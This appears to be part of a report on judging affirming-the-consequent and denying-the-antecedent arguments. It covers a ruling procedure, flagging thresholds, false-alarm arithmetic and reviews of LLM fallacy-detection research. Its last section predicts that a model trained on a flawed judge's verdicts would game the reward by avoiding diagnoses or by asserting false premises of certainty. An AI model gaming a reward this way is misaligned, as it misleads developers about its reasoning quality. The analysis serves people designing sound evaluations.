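An advocate can easily mislead a judge who never asks what else could have crashed the server. The recommended procedure below requires the judge to ask every time. It is based on the probability theory and experiments described so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### A procedure for ruling

1. Identify the form. If it is valid, ask how probable the premises are. If it is affirming the consequent (AC) or denying the antecedent (DA), continue.
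2. Decide whether the arguer claims proof or only likelihood. If the claim is proof, flag the argument as invalid, and use the remaining steps only to say whether a weaker claim would be justified.
3. Name the missing premise. For both AC and DA, it is that q seldom happens without p.
4. List the other ways in which q could come about.
5. Estimate a range for the background rate and for the prior probability of p.
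6. Calculate how much the premises raise the probability of the conclusion and how probable the conclusion ends up, and report the two figures separately.
7. Flag the argument only if the verdict is the same across the whole range. Otherwise, say which fact would settle the matter.

If neither the wording nor the setting settles step 2, the judge should assume the arguer is claiming only that the conclusion is likely. Naming the missing premise in step 3 isn't in itself a criticism, because the audience may already know the background rate.

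A judge who let the background rate be anything from 0 to 100% would never flag a claim that something is likely. Each end of the range a judge allows should therefore match a situation the judge can describe, such as a filter that nobody has cleaned for a year.

### Four rulings

A repairer argues that if a washing machine's drain pump has failed, the drum will be full of water at the end of the cycle. The drum is full, so the repairer concludes that the pump has probably failed. In one house, the repairer has already cleaned the filter, straightened the hose and run the cycle again. In another, nobody has checked anything. The argument is the same AC in both houses, but many more rival causes remain in the second.

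The third argument denies the antecedent. If the shop used a courier, the parcel will arrive by Friday. The shop didn't use a courier, so the parcel probably won't arrive by Friday.

The last argument is a step in a student's proof. If a smooth curve has a minimum at x = 0, its slope there is 0. The curve y = x⁴ has a slope of 0 at x = 0, so it has a minimum there.

The figures in the table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a failed pump leaves the drum full 95% of the time and that a courier delivers by Friday 90% of the time.

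| Argument | P(p) beforehand | Background rate | Rise in the conclusion's probability | Final probability | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, after checks | 10–20% | 1–3% | 0.68–0.81 | 0.78–0.96 | Pass |
| Pump, no checks | 10–20% | 30–60% | 0.05–0.24 | 0.15–0.44 | Flag as overstated |
| Parcel | 30–50% | 20–70% | 0.06–0.35 | 0.30–0.80 | Ask when the shop posted it |
| Minimum of x⁴ | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Flag as invalid |

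In the house without checks, "probably" is wrong at every point in the range, so the judge should flag the argument. But the judge shouldn't call the full drum irrelevant, because it makes a failed pump more likely. To be useful, the judge should say that a blocked filter, a kinked hose or some other cause is more likely overall, and that the repairer should check the filter first.

The parcel argument depends on how often ordinary post would arrive by Friday. If the shop posted the parcel on Thursday, the rate might be 10% to 20%, which would make the conclusion at least 80% probable. If the shop posted it on Monday, the conclusion is probably false. The text doesn't give the day, so the judge should ask when the parcel was posted.

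The student's conclusion is true, but the same step would prove that y = x³ has a minimum at x = 0, which is false. A correct proof would use the fact that x⁴ is 0 at x = 0 and never negative. The judge can stop at step 2 here, because likelihood doesn't count in a proof.

### The threshold for flagging

Let r be the probability that an argument is bad, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If correct rulings cost nothing, the expected costs are:

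flagging: (1 − r) × F

passing: r × M

Flagging is cheaper when r × M is greater than (1 − r) × F, which rearranges to

r > F / (F + M)

If flagging a good argument does as much harm as missing a bad one, the judge should flag any argument that is more likely bad than good. In a writing assistant, a wrong flag might do four times as much harm as a miss, because users soon stop reading the flags. The judge should then flag an argument only if the probability that it is bad is above 0.8. In a review of a safety case, a miss might do nine times as much harm as a wrong flag, so the threshold is 0.1.

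The probability r is the probability that the argument is bad, which is different from the probability that its conclusion is false. Someone who says that a thing will probably happen, when its probability is 0.6, has argued well even if it doesn't happen. For the parcel, r depends on what the judge believes about the background rate, because the argument is bad when that rate is above 50%. If the judge thinks every rate from 20% to 70% is equally likely, two fifths of that range is above 50%, so r is 0.4.

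If either kind of wrong ruling carries a loss of 1, passing the parcel argument has an expected loss of 0.4 and flagging it 0.6. If asking the arguer a question carries a loss of 0.2 and the answer settles the matter, asking is better than either. A judge who can't ask should pass the argument here. In the safety review, however, the same r of 0.4 is well above the threshold of 0.1, so Step 7 is too lenient where misses are very harmful. A judge in that position should pass an argument only if it holds up across the whole range.

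### What false alarms do to a flag

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 arguments are bad and a judge flags 80% of them. How much we can trust a flag then depends on how many of the other 800 arguments the judge also flags.

| False-alarm rate | Bad arguments flagged | Acceptable arguments flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 80 | 2 in 3 |
| 40% | 160 | 320 | 1 in 3 |

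A person who trusts a flag is affirming the consequent. They reason that the judge will probably flag an argument if it is bad, and that this argument was flagged, so it is probably bad. The likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 8 for the first judge and 2 for the second. The odds that an argument is bad start at 1 to 4, so a flag from the first judge raises them to 2 to 1, while a flag from the second raises them only to 1 to 2.

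If a false alarm and a missed bad argument are equally bad, a developer would do better to pass every argument than to use the second judge. Passing everything would produce 200 errors, while the second judge makes 360, of which 320 are false alarms and 40 are missed bad arguments. The first judge makes 120 errors.

Flags are also less reliable when bad arguments are rare. If only 50 of 1,000 arguments are bad, the first judge flags 40 of them but also flags 95 good ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct.

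The same arithmetic applies to the classifier that Singh and colleagues trained, which wrongly flagged 16.6% of one benchmark's valid class and 58.9% of scheme-matched arguments. If 20% of all arguments were bad and the classifier caught 80% of those, 55% of its flags would be correct at the first false-alarm rate, but only 25% at the second.

### Whether models can estimate the rates

An AI judge can follow the procedure only if it can make reasonable estimates in step 5. The closest evidence comes from *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025), which tested two sizes each of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on 144 conditionals set in 12 everyday situations. For each conditional "if p, then q", the models rated from 0 to 100 how probable q is supposing p, and how probable and how acceptable the whole conditional is.

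The conditionals differed in whether p supports q, counts against it or is irrelevant to it. In "if Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", for example, p is irrelevant to q. P(q | p) may still be high, so a model that only estimated P(q | p) would rate this conditional as acceptable.

All four models gave higher ratings when P(q | p) was higher, and most also responded to relevance. For the conditionals in which p supports q, people's average rating was equivalent to 69 out of 100. With no worked examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 66 and the other three models averaged 51 to 56. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Relevance affected the ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, but the 70B version responded strongly to P(q | p) and relevance made almost no further difference to its ratings.

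Each model answered fairly consistently over five attempts, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The estimates also depend on how a developer obtains them. Orth and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to the words of the statements, and these probabilities correlated only weakly (between 0.07 and 0.19) with the model's stated ratings. Worked examples in the prompt also changed the ratings, but didn't reliably bring them closer to people's.

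These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also didn't measure the background rate, P(q | not-p), which is a more lasting limitation. Researchers could get it with the same format by asking the model to suppose that Mark isn't wearing socks and then rate how likely it is that the TV will be working. A developer could collect both conditional estimates and the prior, then calculate the conclusion's probability by formula instead of asking the model for it. Nobody has tested this on AC or DA arguments. A test should use events whose real frequencies are known, because agreement with people's ratings wouldn't show that the estimates are right.

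*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) uses problems that are closer to fault diagnosis. Each has two independent causes of one effect, and the model estimates, for example, how likely one cause is given what it knows about the effect and the other cause. Some prompts give the causes and the effect meaningless names, so the model can't rely on prior knowledge. This format would suit step 4. If either a failed pump or a blocked filter can leave the drum full, finding a blocked filter should make a failed pump less likely. A judge whose estimate doesn't fall has not taken the rival cause into account.

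### Tools that check arguments

Several existing tools do part of this work. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) presents a browser extension that helps readers look for facts an arguer has left out. The extension highlights passages that may contain one of five informal fallacies, suggests web searches about them and displays questions such as whether the writer is being fair. The reader decides whether the claim is true.

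The extension runs on Llama 3 8B, which classified 85% of 630 test items correctly. The paper's counts imply that it flagged only 4 of the 99 items without a fallacy. But those items were scientific facts from a website, not arguments, so the result provides almost no evidence of how often the tool would flag a good argument.

Eighteen people tried the tool on Reddit threads. Each commented on two doubtful passages in one thread with the tool and in another without it. They started more searches with it (4.1 on average, against 2.9) and looked at more results. The researchers did not measure whether people's judgments became more accurate. Three participants admitted treating a claim as false because the tool flagged it, despite its warning against doing so. Another worried that readers would assume everything without a highlight was correct.

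Critical questions are a more direct way to find a missing premise. In *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025) built a system that identifies an argument's scheme, then looks up the scheme's critical questions and answers each one yes or no. They tested the two stages separately.

| Stage and test | F1 score, out of 100 |
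|---|---|
| Naming one of 20 schemes, textbook-style arguments | 99.2 |
| The same classifier, real broadcast debates | 1.0 |
| Naming one of 8 groups of schemes, real debates, after training on some of them | 44.8 |
| Answering critical questions, best trained model | 73.9 |
| Answering critical questions, GPT-4 | 63.5 |

The scheme classifier had evidently learned the layout of the textbook-style arguments, which a language model had written from templates. It almost always failed on the debates, where speakers left out premises. When the correct answer to a critical question was no, GPT-4 answered yes 53.3% of the time. For most of these questions, "yes" supports the argument, so a judge with this bias would accept many bad arguments. Experts agreed only moderately on the answers (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement), so no system could score very highly on this test.

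Even correct yes-or-no answers would lose information that a ruling needs. In the paper's main example, someone argues that gun owners should need training because drivers do. The system checks whether any differences between the two cases weaken the comparison, outputs yes, and marks the argument as potential misinformation. Some difference weakens nearly every analogy, just as something else could nearly always have filled the drum. A ruling on AC needs a number or a range for how often that happens.

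Two other papers, *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) and *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), have language models write the critical questions instead.

Another approach is to ask the model for counterarguments before it rules, which resembles listing rival explanations in step 4. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, had a model write a counterargument, an explanation and a statement of the arguer's goal for each text. The model turned each into a question, and the final prompt ranked the questions by how confident each had made the model in its answer. GPT-4's macro-F1 score for naming the fallacy rose on all five datasets, from 0.11 to 0.71 on climate articles but only from 0.19 to 0.20 on propaganda. On COVID-19 texts it rose from 0.25 to 0.76, although the published percentages are consistent with a test set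 of only 14 items.

Counterarguments helped less than explanations or goals, and sometimes they distracted the model. GPT-4 correctly identified a personal attack in a text about why anyone would lend money to a person who looks unemployed, but changed its answer to a faulty generalisation after a question about combating stereotypes. Some of the generated questions are also worded as if the text must contain a fallacy, such as "What is the logical fallacy in this text and why is it problematic?" The earlier experiments on wording suggest that such questions would make a judge flag more good arguments as fallacious, but Jeong and colleagues don't report false alarms separately.

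The tutor in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* also assumes that the text is fallacious. Twenty people debated with it and rated it significantly better than a plain language model on eight of nine measures. One measure was whether the tutor held its position, which it did in 87.9% of dialogues in automatic tests, compared with 8.7% for the plain model. Holding its position is good only if the tutor is right, and the tests included no sound arguments, so they can't show whether it would concede to a student who correctly defended one.

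### Training a model to deny the antecedent

Walker, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models*, propose changing how developers train the model itself. They argue that ordinary training teaches a model to predict q from p but not what to expect when p is false. They would add a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

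loss = −Σ log P(q | p) + λ × −Σ log(1 − P(q | not-p))

The first term is small when the model gives q a high probability after p, and the second, weighted by λ, is small when the model gives q a low probability after not-p. The paper calls this a computational version of denying the antecedent.

A model needs to learn how often q occurs without p, but the second term is always smallest when P(q | not-p) is zero, whatever the real background rate. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, but some people who have never smoked also get it. This training would push the model to predict that they don't. The model would be making the same assumption as Floridi's "quick and dirty" shortcuts, and would become overconfident in the arguments that need care.

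A small change would fix this. If q occurs in a share b of the cases without p, the second term could be

−[b × log P(q | not-p) + (1 − b) × log(1 − P(q | not-p))]

This is smallest when the model's estimate equals b. Ordinary training would also minimise it if the data included the cases without p in their real proportions, so better data may be enough. Nobody has tested either version, and Walker and colleagues did not train a model with their loss.

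The paper tests four small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on 100 medical and 100 environmental statements of the form "if p then q", and on rearranged versions of each. The models accepted "if q then p" for 41% to 64% of the medical statements, and "if not-p then not-q" for 41% to 67%. This shows that the models often read conditionals backwards. However, the paper also counts "if not-q then not-p" as a fallacy. In the textbook logic the paper relies on, this is equivalent to the original statement, so some of the reported errors are correct answers.

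### A test set of paired arguments

None of these tests shows whether a judge can tell a good AC from a bad one. A developer could test this with pairs of arguments that differ only in the background rate. The two washing machine arguments are such a pair. They have the same conditional, second premise and conclusion, but one sentence about the filter and hose differs, and that difference changes the correct ruling. This test set is a recommendation that builds on the four towns example, and nobody has run it yet.

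The developer should score whole pairs as well as single arguments. A judge that rules on form alone gives both arguments in a pair the same verdict, so it never gets a pair right.

| Judge | Single arguments right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on form alone | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Makes 10% false alarms and 20% misses, independently | 85% | 72% |

The developer should also report false alarms and misses separately for AC and for DA, because an average could hide a judge that accepts every AC and rejects every DA.

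The sentence that differs between paired arguments must not reveal the answer. If only the bad arguments mention a blocked filter, a judge could learn to flag any argument that mentions a rival cause. Half of the good arguments should mention a rival cause and say that it is rare. The word "probably" should appear in both arguments of a pair or in neither. In some pairs, the background rate should stay the same while the prior changes, so that a judge can't succeed by using the background rate alone.

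The labels need to stay correct even when people reasonably disagree about the rates. One way to ensure this is to keep only pairs in which the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7 in the good argument and at most 0.3 in the bad one. People should then check a sample without seeing the judge's rulings. Singh and colleagues hid eight known fallacies among the arguments their volunteers checked, and each volunteer caught six or seven. Developers can do the same to tell whether their checkers are paying attention.

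The test also has to include enough good arguments to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If a judge wrongly flags 10 of 100 good arguments, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. If it flags 40 of 400, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. Because the prompt's wording strongly affects false alarms, the developer should choose the prompt before seeing any results, then repeat the test with a few other prompts.

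### What the judge's mistakes would teach

Suppose a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, with a reward of 1 for each argument the judge passes and 0 for each one it flags. If the false-alarm rate is f and the miss rate is m, a good argument earns 1 − f on average and a bad one earns m. The model's incentive to argue well is the difference:

1 − f − m

With 10% false alarms and 20% misses, the difference is 0.7. If false alarms rise to 40%, it falls to 0.4. As long as the errors are random, the model would probably learn more slowly but still in the right direction.

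Errors that depend on the form are much worse. A judge that flags every instance of affirming the consequent has a false-alarm rate of 100% and a miss rate of 0% on these arguments, so the difference in score between sound and unsound ones is zero. The model gains nothing by checking the filter before it blames the pump, and it scores higher if it avoids diagnosis. Suppose a rubric gives three of its ten points for containing no fallacy and two for naming the likely cause. An answer that correctly blames the pump after the checks would get 10 from an accurate judge but gets 7 from this one. An answer that lists some possible causes without choosing one gets 8.

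The model could also keep the diagnosis and remove the visible fallacy by writing that only a failed pump leaves the drum full. The argument would then be valid, and a judge that checks only form would pass it, but the new premise is false. Training would have replaced a reasonable claim about likelihood with an unjustified claim of certainty.

A judge that passes every plausible diagnosis also gives a difference of zero, because it misses all the bad ones. If the judge is more likely to reject a diagnosis when the text mentions a rival cause, as people are, the model being judged will score higher by leaving rival causes out.

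No experiment has trained a model on verdicts about AC and DA, so these effects are predictions from the arithmetic. Before training, a developer can calculate 1 − f − m for each form from the paired test set, and leave the fallacy criterion out of the reward if the result is close to zero. After training, the developer could ask the model itself to diagnose the washing machine in both houses. It should blame the pump in the house where the repairer has done the checks, and ask someone to clean the filter in the other house.
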